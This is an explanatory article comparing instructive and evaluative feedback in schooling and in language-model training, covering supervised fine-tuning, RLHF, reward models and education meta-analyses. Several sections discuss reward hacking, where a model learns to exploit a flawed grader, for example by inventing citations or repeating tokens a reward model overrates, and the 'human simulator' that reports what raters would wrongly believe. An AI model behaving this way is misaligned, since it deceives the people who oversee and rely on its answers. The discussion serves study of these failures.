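# Instructive and evaluative feedback in human teaching and in language model training

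## What the two kinds of feedback are, and how each trains a language model

Instructive feedback gives a learner the correct response, while evaluative feedback rates the learner's own response without supplying a better one. Teachers use both. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also use both when they show a model examples of good answers and grade the answers it produces. A worry about grading in both settings is that a learner may discover what earns a high mark without discovering what the teacher meant the mark to reward.

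A pupil has to write a history essay that cites real sources, and she makes up two of her five references. One teacher gives her a model essay whose bibliography lists real books. The model essay would be the same if she had invented all five references or handed in nothing. Another teacher reads her essay and writes only 6/10 at the bottom. That mark depends on what she wrote, but she can't work out from it what a 10 would have looked like, or whether the teacher checked the references or marked her down for her handwriting.

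### Sutton and Barto's distinction

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) distinguish two kinds of feedback by whether they depend on the action the learner took. Purely instructive feedback is independent of that action, while purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on it. Evaluative feedback indicates how good the action was, but not whether it was the best or worst one possible. It is the basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Instructive feedback is the basis of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answers.

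In the first edition of the book, Sutton and Barto give an example with 100 possible actions, of which the learner picks number 32. An evaluating teacher returns a score, say 7.2. An instructing teacher replies that number 67 would have been correct. The learner can use the instruction at once, but it can't use the score until it has another to compare it with. 7.2 might be the highest score possible, and the learner has to try some of the other 99 actions to find out.

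A learner that gets only evaluation therefore needs to explore. Sutton and Barto simulated 2,000 problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards. A learner that always took the action with the best average so far found the truly best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of that action had scored badly and it never went back. A pupil who gets sevens with invented references may be stuck in the same way, because unless she tries real ones she never sees the nine they would get. Exploring also has a drawback, because a learner that keeps whatever scores well will keep even things the teacher never had in mind.

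A second difference gets less attention but probably matters more here. A supervised learner, as Sutton and Barto put it, follows the instructive information it receives and does not influence it. A pupil's work affects her marks but not the model essay. Learning from evaluation consists of changing one's behavior to get a better evaluation. Exploiting a grader, which means earning high marks by means that don't meet the standard, requires a signal that responds to the learner's behavior.

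In simple cases, evaluative feedback can give the same information as instructive feedback. On a true-or-false question, telling a student that an answer is wrong also reveals the right one. Sutton and Barto show that this fails when outcomes depend on chance. If two actions succeed 10% and 20% of the time, most attempts fail, and a learner that treats each failure as proof that the other action is correct will keep switching between them. If they succeed 80% and 90% of the time, a learner that treats success as proof that an action is correct can easily settle on the worse one.

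### Feedback as teachers give it

Few teachers give purely instructive or purely evaluative feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, Barto (2003) lists what a trainer does for somebody learning a movement: tells or shows them what to do, guides their limbs, gives hints about the difficult parts, and says when they have improved or done badly. He places such feedback on a range from specific standards of correctness to nonspecific evaluation. He thinks people may be unable to learn motor skills without evaluative feedback, because it is easier to get than more specific feedback. For example, a basketball player can see whether the ball went in, but nobody can give her the right sequence of muscle commands.

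On this rough scale, the simplest feedback on the essay is verification feedback, a tick or a cross. A mark such as 6/10 also shows how good the essay is. Correct-answer feedback supplies the right response, such as a whole model essay or the proper reference for one bad footnote. Elaborated feedback adds an explanation, a hint or a worked solution. For example, the teacher might write, "I couldn't find this book in any catalogue, so a reader has no way to check your claim." The teacher can also state the criterion outright, by telling the class that every source must exist and support the sentence that cites it.

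Ticks and marks are evaluative, and a correct answer is instructive. Explanations and stated criteria go beyond Sutton and Barto's pair. An explanation depends on what the pupil wrote, as a mark does, yet it also carries information about what would have been right. A stated criterion is the same for every essay, like a model answer, but it is a rule and gives her nothing to copy. Both will matter later, because a pupil who has been lucky enough to get one no longer needs to guess the standard from examples or from numbers. (Whether she then does better is an empirical question, on which education researchers have run a great many trials.)

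### From pretraining to a chatbot

A language model begins with pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This is technically already instruction, since the token that came next is the right answer whatever the model predicted, but it teaches the model to continue documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the training that follows, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

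Those later stages are called post-training, and the first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with a demonstration of a good response, and adjust the model to make each token of that response more probable. OpenAI's post *expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the demonstrations as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes SFT as imitation of an expert, with imitation's usual weaknesses: the result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and the model's errors can compound once its own output leads it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

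The next stage starts with raters choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert introduces this practice by asking whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to choose between a good and a bad example. For his test case, a poem about an optimistic goldfish, most people would rather choose. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these choices. It is usually a further-trained copy of the fine-tuned model, and it outputs a single number that estimates how much people would like a given response.

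The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The language model receives prompts and writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score covers the response as a whole, so it doesn't show which sentences helped or hurt. Lambert contrasts this with SFT much as Sutton and Barto would, saying that the training conveys what a better response looks like but doesn't give the model a specific response to learn. He explains that developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, to keep it from over-optimizing the score. He reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used about 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for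 the reinforcement learning.

Where a program can check the answer, developers do not need a reward model. They run the model's code against unit tests, or compare its solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, and use the outcome as the reward. The Tülu 3 team, which included Lambert, named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's self-published book, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste by using a learned model as the judge, and training with verifiable rewards teaches judgment by using a program to check answers.

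| Step | Learner | What the learner receives | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Language model | A response to reproduce, the same whatever the model would have written | Instructive |
| Reward-model training | Reward model | The rater's choice between two responses | Instructive |
| RL against the reward model | Language model | A score for its own response | Evaluative |
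| RL against a checker | Language model | Pass, fail or partial credit for its own response | Evaluative |

In the second row, the rater evaluates the language model's work by comparing two answers, but the rater's choice is instructive feedback for the reward model. It is the correct answer to the question "which of these did the person prefer?", and it stays the same whatever the reward model predicted.

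### Two learners in RLHF

RLHF therefore trains two models with different objectives. Developers train the reward model to predict the grader's judgments. They train the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the system that acts, to get a high score from the reward model, so neither model is trained directly to meet the criterion.

If raters like answers with references but seldom look them up, a reward model that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would score an invented reference as highly as a real one. The policy would then receive the same reward for inventing sources as for finding them, and inventing is often easier. The reward model can also make errors unrelated to the raters' judgments. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. In his course notes, he calls the accuracy of a reward model "a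 proxy for a proxy", since the reward model approximates a set of comparisons that only partly captures what people want.

An automatic checker, such as a test suite, removes the second of these sources of error because it scores the policy's output without a learned model. The first remains in a different form, because people write the tests and a program can pass them without doing what the programmer wanted.

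Some recent training recipes also mix the two kinds of feedback, which makes the labels harder to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, went through fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Its developers then sampled responses from the resulting model, filtered them, and used about 800,000 samples for another round of fine-tuning, according to Lambert. The feedback in that round was instructive in form, but much of it consisted of the model's own responses that had passed a grader, so the demonstrations could include the kinds of errors the grader tended to miss.

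By 2026 several developers had added multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match, token by token, the probabilities that specialist teacher models assign. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, according to Lambert, and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. This method falls between purely instructive and purely evaluative feedback, because the student's own writing determines where the teaching happens but the teacher supplies what should come next. So nobody can tell which kind of feedback produced a finished chatbot's habit just by observing the habit. Finding out requires experiments that vary the feedback and keep everything else the same.

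### Inferring the criterion and exploiting the grader

Which kind of feedback leads a learner to work out the standard behind the teacher's judgments, and which leads it to produce whatever gets approved? We call this standard the criterion. For the essay, the criterion is that the sources exist and support the pupil's claims. The grader is the person or system that gives the marks, whether a teacher, a rater, a reward model or a checker.

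As long as the teacher checks every reference, work that meets the criterion is also the work that wins approval. A pupil who understands why sources matter and a pupil who has only noticed what this teacher rewards will both hand in real references, so their marks don't distinguish them. Suppose a substitute then counts the references without checking that they exist. If a pupil still cites real books, that is evidence that she inferred the criterion. If she adds invented references and gets a ten, she is exploiting the grader, which is called reward hacking in machine learning. The test is therefore how a learner behaves when meeting the criterion and winning approval require different things. Doing well by the criterion in those cases indicates that the learner inferred it, while getting high marks but failing the criterion indicates exploitation.

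A learner can fail the first test without failing the second. The pupil may write a poor essay and get a poor mark because she never found the library. Or she may know that sources should be real but invent them because nobody checks. Both tests measure behavior, so on their own they don't distinguish a learner that missed the criterion from one that understood it but had no reason to act on it.

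Machine-learning researchers routinely test a model on examples it hasn't seen, which catches overfitting, the memorizing of training examples. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimization, where the model gets better at what the grader measures, even on new examples, but the measure was flawed from the start. Similarly, a pupil who has learned to please the substitute will please him again next week on a fresh topic, so new essays don't help unless somebody else marks them by the criterion. An out-of-distribution test, which uses situations unlike those in training, doesn't help either if the old grader still issues the scores.

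In practice this means tracking the reward separately from the quality it is meant to measure. Verma mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which he could only know because he was measuring accuracy separately. This is one practitioner's run, but it shows the pattern to look for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one fixed reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimized responses against the second, and tracked the score from the first. The fixed model is only a stand-in for what people want, but the experimenters could consult it as often as they liked, which would be expensive with paid human raters.

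The first test also applies to learners taught by demonstration. A pupil who has studied ten model essays but never received a mark may learn the layout of a bibliography (author, title, publisher, year) and fill it with invented books. She has missed the criterion even though she had no grader to exploit.

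## What each signal can and cannot tell a learner

### Bits in an answer and in a mark

A pupil faces a question with ten possible answers and has no idea which one is right. If her teacher shows her the answer, ten equally likely possibilities shrink to one. Information theory counts this in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, so the teacher has given her $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. If she guesses and the teacher only marks the guess, she has one chance in ten of getting a tick and learning just as much. Otherwise she gets a cross, which rules out one answer, leaves nine, and is worth 0.15 bits. On average the mark gives her

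$$0.1 \times \log_2 10 + 0.9 \times \log_2 \tfrac{10}{9} = 0.47 \text{ bits,}$$

or about a seventh of what she'd get from seeing the answer.

Longer work widens the gap, because a longer sample essay gives the learner more words to copy, while the mark is still a single number. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's study of a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, estimates that the information from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens in the answer, while reinforcement learning yields a roughly constant amount per attempt, regardless of length. In one of the company's runs, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. At the same rate, the 5.3 million attempts that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training supplied about 5.3 million bits,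 or two-thirds of a megabyte.

It is a bit odd that reinforcement learning works at all for language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that the reward is often a single pass or fail at the end of a text that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Most of the information in a demonstration may be useless to a learner. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter. A pupil with a model essay has to treat its real sources, its semicolons and the length of its title as equally instructive. But when a pupil gets marks on many attempts, the features that affect the mark go up and down with it, and the rest average out. Morris and colleagues therefore guessed that a learner that can store very little would do better with marks.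 They trained a 7.6-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems but let the training adjust only 13 numbers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, the results were 95% and 84%.

That fits the hypothesis, although the test covers only mathematics with an exact checker. The paper also notes that this family of models may have met similar problems in pretraining, in which case the training had little left to add. The argument also implies a problem when graders make mistakes, because anything that correlates with the mark stands out from the noise. If answers with invented sources tend to get high marks, inventing sources will stand out as clearly as a real virtue would.

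A score also discards most of what the grader noticed. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two comments, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. Both might become a reward of 0.8, and a learner that receives only the 0.8 can't tell which fault to fix.

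### The price of finding out

Learning theorists compare the two kinds of feedback by the learner's regret, which is the gap between its score over $T$ rounds and the score it would have earned by repeating the single best action every round. With full-information feedback, the learner finds out after each round how each of the $K$ possible actions would have scored, and the best regret it can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$. With bandit feedback (named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine), it finds out only the score of the action it took, and the best regret it can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{TK}$.

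In both cases total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, and even a learner that gets only marks will do well eventually. Under full information, each round gives evidence about every action, so adding actions increases regret only slightly. A bandit learner's regret grows much faster with the number of actions, because it has to try each one separately, and often enough to tell a good action from a lucky result. Over 10,000 rounds with ten actions, leaving out constant factors, the formulas give a regret of about 150 under full information and 320 for the bandit learner. With a thousand actions, they give about 260 and 3,160.

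Showing a learner the right answer gives full information when exactly one answer is right, because all the others must be wrong. A model essay gives less information, because it is an example of one good essay and doesn't show how good other essays are.

Regret is a shortfall in marks. A pupil who discovers that the substitute teacher never checks references, and so makes hers up, has almost no regret. The rates therefore describe how fast a learner finds out what the grader rewards, which may not be what the teacher wanted.

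Taken literally, $\sqrt{TK}$ would also make it hopeless to teach essay writing with marks, because the number of possible essays is enormous. A pretrained language model avoids this problem because it starts with most of its probability on a comparatively tiny set of sensible texts. It has to find the good ones among those, so the starting point is very important.

### Whose answers the update runs over

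*Select and Improve* (2026) sets out the two training objectives in one notation. SFT maximizes the log-probability of the teacher's answers, and RL maximizes the average reward of the learner's own answers. Training follows the gradient of the objective, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase it fastest. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ to which the learner gives probability $p(y \mid x)$, the gradients are

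$$\text{SFT:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{teacher}} \big[ \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \big]$$

$$\text{RL:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{learner}} \big[ R(x,y) \, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \big]$$

The term $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ is the change that makes answer $y$ more likely, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. SFT averages this change over answers the teacher wrote, while RL averages it over answers the learner wrote, weighting each by its reward $R$. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the RL update is the SFT update applied to the learner's own answers that passed.

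Many current methods also subtract an average from each reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of this training, describes algorithms in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the trainer compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. When every answer in the group gets the same reward, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt.

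The SFT average is taken over the teacher's answers, so it never includes the learner's own mistakes. Suppose a pupil writes a 20-sentence essay and has a 1% chance in each sentence of making a mistake, such as citing a book that doesn't exist. The essays she learned from contain no such mistakes, so she has never seen how a good writer would recover from one. If she bases everything after the mistake on the nonexistent book, she spoils about two sentences per essay on average, compared with 0.2 if she could recover at once. Without recovery, she spoils about seven sentences in a 40-sentence essay, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of spoiled sentences. Jiang and colleagues listed this compounding of errors among the weaknesses of imitation.

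The pupil's trouble with longer tasks may be less inevitable than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues report a recent result showing that a learner that minimized the SFT loss exactly would have a performance guarantee that doesn't weaken as tasks get longer. Nobody can find the exact minimum for a neural network, though, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. So the trouble comes from copying imperfectly, and it's unclear how imperfectly today's models copy. In RL, the teacher at least marks the work in which the pupil makes her mistakes.

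RL has the opposite limitation. It averages reward over the answers the learner gives, so it can't reinforce an answer the learner never gives. A model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has about a 72% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in 100,000, that chance is 0.03%, and almost every batch of attempts would contain no correct answer to reinforce.

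*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports the results of running the same kind of training on several of the open Qwen models from different starting points. The base version of Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps, then quickly climbed to full reward. A version of Qwen3-8B whose fine-tuning had prepared it for the task ended up matching the target every time, while the base version finished at 0%. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, any method that learns from a mark on the final outcome may need exponentially many marks to improve significantly on the base model. It also notes that researchers disagree about the typical case. Some find that RL mostly sharpens what the base model already does, and others find that it adds something new.

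The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that if a model never replies "I don't know", no grader can reward it for admitting ignorance. He suggests first using supervised training to get the model to say it sometimes. The same limitation also protects against exploits, because a pupil who has never thought of inventing a reference can't discover that doing so is rewarded.

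### Criteria that fit the same evidence

Feedback helps a learner choose between two criteria only if the criteria predict different feedback. Suppose all ten of the pupil's model essays cite five real books from university presses. The essays fit "sources must exist", but they also fit "cite five things" and "cite university presses". More varied demonstrations would eliminate some of these criteria. For example, one good essay with three references would rule out "cite five things". But no demonstration from this teacher could rule out "write whatever this teacher would write".

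For marks, a similar rival rule is "write whatever this grader accepts". It fits every mark the grader has given or will give, including the mistaken ones, so more marks from the same grader can't rule it out and can easily count in its favor. Suppose the pupil starts out 99 to 1 in favor of "sources must exist" over this rival. She expects a teacher who cares whether sources exist to pass an invented one 5% of the time by accident, but under the rival rule she expects this grader to pass one 90% of the time. Each invented source that passes multiplies the odds for the rival by 18. After two, she should think the rival about three times as likely as the rule she started with.

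She could instead conclude that the grader cares about real sources but is very bad at checking them. If she assumes an error rate of 90%, this hypothesis predicts the same marks as its rival, so she can't use the marks to choose between them. She has to rely on her prior beliefs or on other evidence, such as marks from a second grader with different blind spots or a teacher's explanation of what the marks are for.

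Zeng and colleagues mention a milder version of this problem, in which preference data never determine a unique reward function. The standard model of how raters choose depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change the model's predictions. Fixing the reward of one reference answer removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't rule out the rival, because that doubt is about what the raters' choices represent.

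In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined training a system to answer people's questions about what an AI knows, using questions whose answers people can judge. The system might learn to report what the AI knows, or it might become a "human simulator", which predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as people judge correctly, both strategies produce the same answers and get the same marks. When something has fooled the people, the strategies produce different answers, and the human simulator gives the one the people would wrongly approve.

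A learner that perfectly optimized either the SFT or the RL objective would adopt the corresponding rival. Zeng and colleagues show that minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing a measure of the distance between the demonstrator's distribution of answers and the learner's. This distance is zero when the learner writes every answer exactly as often as the demonstrator would. RL with no other constraint reaches its maximum when the learner gives only the answers that the grader scores highest. In both cases, the learner would meet the criterion only as far as the teacher's own writing or marking did.

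Evaluative feedback is more dangerous than instructive feedback. A teacher may cite only real books in her own writing but never check the references in her students' work. A learner who imitates her writing sees only real citations, while one who is rewarded for her approval can earn it with invented ones. People generally accept many things they would never produce themselves, and RL can find these because it searches for whatever people accept.

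Goldberg, however, argues from learning theory that marks are preferable. A demonstrator decides which examples the learner sees, so a careless or hostile one can leave out the important cases and let the learner settle on a wrong rule. A learner that can make its own attempts and ask whether they're right can test the rule, and the teacher has to reveal that it's wrong. He adds that this works only if the teacher answers truthfully. His argument therefore doesn't cover the human simulator problem, which begins when the grader is sincerely mistaken.

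### Invented sources under a careless grader

To see how much harm a small flaw in the grader can do, suppose a model answers history questions with sources. The grader approves 80% of its honest answers and rejects the rest as dull or incomplete. He approves 90% of the answers with invented sources, because he checks very few sources and the invented ones always support the claim perfectly. At first, the model invents sources in 10% of its answers.

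Write $\beta$ for the weight of the RLHF penalty on drifting from the starting model, $p_0$ for the starting probability of an answer and $r$ for its reward. The best trade-off between reward and drift then has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive:

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y) \, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reward is the approval rate and there are only two kinds of answer, the rewards differ by 0.1, so training multiplies the odds of inventing by $\exp(0.1/\beta)$. Those odds start at 1 to 9. The multiplier is 2.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 148 with $\beta = 0.02$, a much weaker penalty.

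| | Answers with invented sources | Answers the grader approves |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 81% |
| After training, $\beta = 0.1$ | 23% | 82% |
| After training, $\beta = 0.02$ | 94% | 89% |

The last model would look like the best of the three to anyone who watched only the approval rate. Optimization turns the grader's fairly small bias into a nearly complete change of behavior.

The outcome depends on how often the model invents sources before training. With the weaker penalty, a model that starts by inventing sources in 0.1% of its answers ends up doing so in 13%. If it never invents any, the share stays at zero because the formula multiplies the starting probability. The outcome also depends on which kind of answer the grader favors. If he had approved only 70% of the invented answers, the same training would have cut invention from 10% to 0.07%. If inventions always pass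 when he doesn't check and always fail when he does, he is checking one answer in ten and would need to check more than one in five to reverse the incentive. In this example, a modest difference in how often the grader checks the catalogue determines whether evaluative feedback greatly helps or greatly harms honesty, so such feedback isn't inherently bad for honesty.

Selecting demonstrations with the same grader moves the model in the same direction, but more slowly. Suppose developers fine-tune the model on the answers he approves, and it copies them perfectly. The rate of invention rises from 10% to 11.1%. If they repeat this with each new model's answers, the rate passes 50% in the nineteenth round.

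(Real training only approximates the exact solution, and real answers don't come in two kinds, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.)

### Demonstrations beyond what the learner knows

In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that even perfectly accurate demonstrations can teach a model to make up answers, without any grader. According to The Decoder's report of his talk, he treats a pretrained model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as training in how to retrieve them. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". The model has already stored this fact, so it learns to answer from its store. Suppose the data also ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", but the model has stored nothing about that film. Although the answer is correct, the model learns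 to produce a plausible title without having the fact stored.

In Goldberg's longer version of the argument, the model might merely memorize the new question and answer, which does no harm. But developers fine-tune models so that they generalize, and a model that generalizes from answers it didn't know will make things up. The demonstration writers can't prevent this by writing only true answers, because they don't know what the model knows.

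The pupil who copies the layout of a bibliography and fills it with invented books is in the same position. Her teacher follows the rule "cite what you have read", which she can't follow because she hasn't read anything. She doesn't even learn to write what her teacher would write, because the teacher would not have invented a book.

The argument also applies to training one model on another's answers. Schulman predicted that a small model trained to copy ChatGPT would hallucinate (state false things fluently) more often, because it stores fewer facts than ChatGPT. Goldberg added that the small model might learn to decline questions it could have answered if ChatGPT had declined them.

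Readers objected in the comments under Goldberg's post. One argued that if training updates the whole network, the model acquires the new fact, as in pretraining, so the training should not teach it to lie. Another asked for evidence and said that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the fine-tuned models hallucinated less than both the base models and the RLHF models.

### Later tests of the argument

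The first controlled evidence came a year later. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the examples that agreed with what it already knew, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. So the first commenter was right that a model can learn the facts, but wrong that this solves the problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that hallucination worsened with a higher share of unknown facts, including on kinds of knowledge that the new facts didn't concern.

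These results agree with Schulman's prediction, but they could also be explained by training on new facts damaging the old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly hurt its performance on those from pretraining, before it had properly learned the new ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the explanations. They first reproduced the effect. When the training data contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other facts that the model already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it held steady when the data contained only known facts. Then they taught models the countries of made-up places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random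 codes for names. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, both sets should have done the same damage, because the model knew nothing about either. With a million new places, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes reduced it by at most four. With 10,000 places, the damage increased step by step as the researchers made the names more realistic.

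That's strong evidence that new facts interfere with old ones stored under similar names, but it is weaker evidence against Schulman than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman and Goldberg were mostly worried about whether a model makes something up or says it doesn't know when it never had the answer. A model could retain every old fact and still have learned to make up answers to those questions.

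Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the demonstrations in a fine-tuning dataset into single claims. To check whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, had already learned each claim, they asked it five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. They then built three versions of the dataset with the same prompts and the same 302 examples of declining to answer. The versions differed only in which factual claims stayed in the other 1,777 responses. Finally, they trained a model on each version and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

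| Share of factual claims in training that the model knew | Biographies it declined to write | Claims supported by evidence, in those it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other demonstrations stayed within its knowledge refused often, as one would expect if copying unknown answers teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Training on half unknown claims did about as much harm as training on all unknown claims, so the harm did not rise linearly here.

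This result is tentative because the test covers one model and one dataset, another program did the fact-checking, and the responses in the 0% version contained fewer claims on average. The cautious model also gave fewer true claims than the 50% model, 2,679 against 4,268. In a related run, Becker and colleagues trained a model on data filtered this way, and it refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts. Most of these were requests for creative writing, which require no facts.

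Goldberg concluded that truthful answers require RL, since the demonstrator can't know what the learner knows. But Becker and colleagues found out roughly what the learner knew by quizzing it, and copying then worked a good deal better. Goldberg's argument therefore seems to apply more to demonstrations that ignore what the learner knows than to demonstrations in general. An earlier method, which replaced the human answers with the base model's own instead of quizzing it, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in their comparison, perhaps because those answers already contained errors.

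The evidence is weaker for the other half of the argument, that scoring a model's answers stops it from bluffing. Goldberg expected made-up answers to score badly in the long run, which would teach the model to rely on what it knows or abstain. Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on public versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The model declined to write 9 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferences and 229 after RL with verifiable rewards, and the share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 52%. These results fit Goldberg's prediction, but the stages also differed in their data, so the kind of feedback may not be the cause.

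The cure also depends on raters who can recognize a made-up answer. Schulman himself said that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters don't always have the information to verify a claim. If a made-up answer sounds right to them, their ratings will reinforce it.

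## Trials and meta-analyses of feedback in education

Education researchers have compared kinds of feedback since at least the 1960s, mostly on tasks with an answer key. Graders check answers against the key, so pupils rarely have a chance to fool them with a made-up answer. These trials measure how much pupils gain from a tick, a correct answer or an explanation, and some also test whether the learning carries over to new problems.

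### Ticks, answers and explanations compared

A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials. To put different tests on one scale, researchers convert each result to an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the two groups divided by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{feedback}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

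Suppose pupils without feedback average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. An effect size of 0.3 means that pupils with feedback average 64.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil with feedback scores higher than 62% of the pupils without it. But the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal, so if you picked one pupil at random from each group, the one with feedback would score higher only about 58% of the time.

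*Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students’ Learning Outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) pooled 70 effect sizes from 40 studies in which a computer responded to pupils' answers to individual questions. Verification feedback (a tick or a cross) had an average effect of 0.05, correct-answer feedback 0.32, and elaborated feedback, such as an explanation, 0.49. On the test above, a tick or a cross would raise a pupil's score by less than one point, the right answer by almost five, and an explanation by about seven.

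Van der Kleij and colleagues also separated lower-order outcomes, such as remembering a fact, from higher-order ones, such as applying it to a new problem. The advantage of elaborated feedback over the two simpler kinds was especially clear for higher-order outcomes. This finding is relevant to inferring the criterion, because a pupil who has only memorized answers can't extend them to a new case.

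These averages come from different studies, though, which differed in more than their feedback. The effects were largest in mathematics, where the feedback was mostly elaborated, while studies of languages and social sciences more often used ticks or correct answers. Part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 may therefore be due to the subject. Individual effects also ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so in some studies the pupils with feedback did a good deal worse.

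Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong (2019), in *Supporting learning from text*, studied a narrower task, learning from a text one has just read. They pooled 104 comparisons covering 6,124 readers, from primary school to university, and found an average effect of 0.35. The three kinds of feedback ranked in the same order as before when the questions and feedback came after the whole text, but not when they interrupted the reading.

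| Meta-analysis | Right or wrong | Correct answer | Elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Kleij and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Swart and colleagues, feedback after reading | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Swart and colleagues, feedback during reading | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. Swart and colleagues suggest that a long message in the middle of a text disrupts the reader more than a tick does, and that this cancels the benefit of its extra information. In the row above, the 0.92 comes from only six comparisons, and its lead over correct answers could also be due to chance. The lead of both over verification is less likely to be.

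They also describe an experiment by Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2013) that compared explanations with correct answers directly. The explanations made no difference on questions that asked for a definition from the text, but readers who had received them did better on questions that required an inference. It makes sense that a correct answer is enough for a pupil who will face the same question again, and that an explanation helps when the next question is different.

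*Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes* (Mertens, Finn and Lindner, 2022) is a network meta-analysis of 163 effect sizes from 77 experiments. If some trials compare explanations with no feedback and others compare ticks with no feedback, researchers can use this method to estimate the difference between explanations and ticks, even if no trial compared them directly. Elaborated feedback, such as explanations, was the most likely to be best for both recall and transfer to new problems. Verification, such as ticks, was less effective than the other kinds of feedback for both outcomes.

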